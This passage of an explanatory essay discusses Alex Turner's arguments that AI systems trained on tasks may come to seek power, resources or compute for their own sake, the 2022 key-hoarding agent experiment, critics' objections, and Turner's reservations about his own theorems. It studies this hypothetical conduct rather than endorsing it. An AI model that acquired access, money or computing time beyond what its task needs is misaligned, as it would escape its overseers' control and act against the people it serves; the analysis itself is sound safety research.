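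In a post on TurnTrout, Turner argues that there is a "decent chance" that an AI system will come to seek power for itself and not only for the user's benefit. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some power, so training will repeatedly reinforce whatever the system did to gain it. Turner's account of learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* supports this argument. He writes that rewarding a system for picking up rubbish strengthens the routines that recognise and seek rubbish, and doesn't usually make reward itself the system's goal. A routine for gaining resources could become stronger in the same way.

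One reader objected that it makes no sense to attribute desires to the parts of a network. According to a paraphrase in a comment on *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner answered that the whole agent would have the desire, not the parts, which only carry out pieces of the computation.

Thorstad thinks the key collector is weak evidence about advanced systems, because it was a very simple agent that had seen few situations. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on more varied material. GPT-4o's response to him described hoarding keys as counterproductive. But a person can explain why hoarding is foolish and still hoard, so a more useful test is to make the means, such as keys, worthless and see whether the system stops pursuing them.

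Training on varied tasks could also make a system either more or less likely to treat a means as an end. A system that sees many tasks where extra keys are useless has a chance to learn when keys help. But access, money and computing time help with nearly every task, so training may rarely penalise a system for wanting more of them than it needs. The 2022 experiment shows that training can make a small agent treat one particular means as an end. Turner's argument gives a reason to check whether larger agents come to treat power the same way, but it is not evidence that they have.

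If it does happen, the reassuring argument fails at its third step as well as its fourth, because a system could have a drive that nobody meant to build in. The alarming argument would gain support for its third step, but that support would come from how developers trained the system, not from the number of goals that favour having options.

### Turner's reservations about his own theorems

Turner has tried to limit what people conclude from his work. In an early explanation on TurnTrout, he says he is describing a regularity across the goals readers might have, not advising them when to seek power for their own goals.

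He later became more critical. In a note on his second paper, also on TurnTrout, he writes that the first one "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the system's goal. He also calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for work on AI safety, and thinks common worries about "utility maximization" are subtly misguided. Whenever he imagined posting the second paper, he felt that sharing the result would "just make it worse".

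*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) argues that there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence without being given a large task. It warns instead about people turning models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. Such a system could seek power without any preference for it, because power can be useful for completing the project.

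He hasn't withdrawn the mathematics. He is still proud of the first paper and thinks the second has a real chance of applying to realistic agents. He still considers the results informative about systems that choose by outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.
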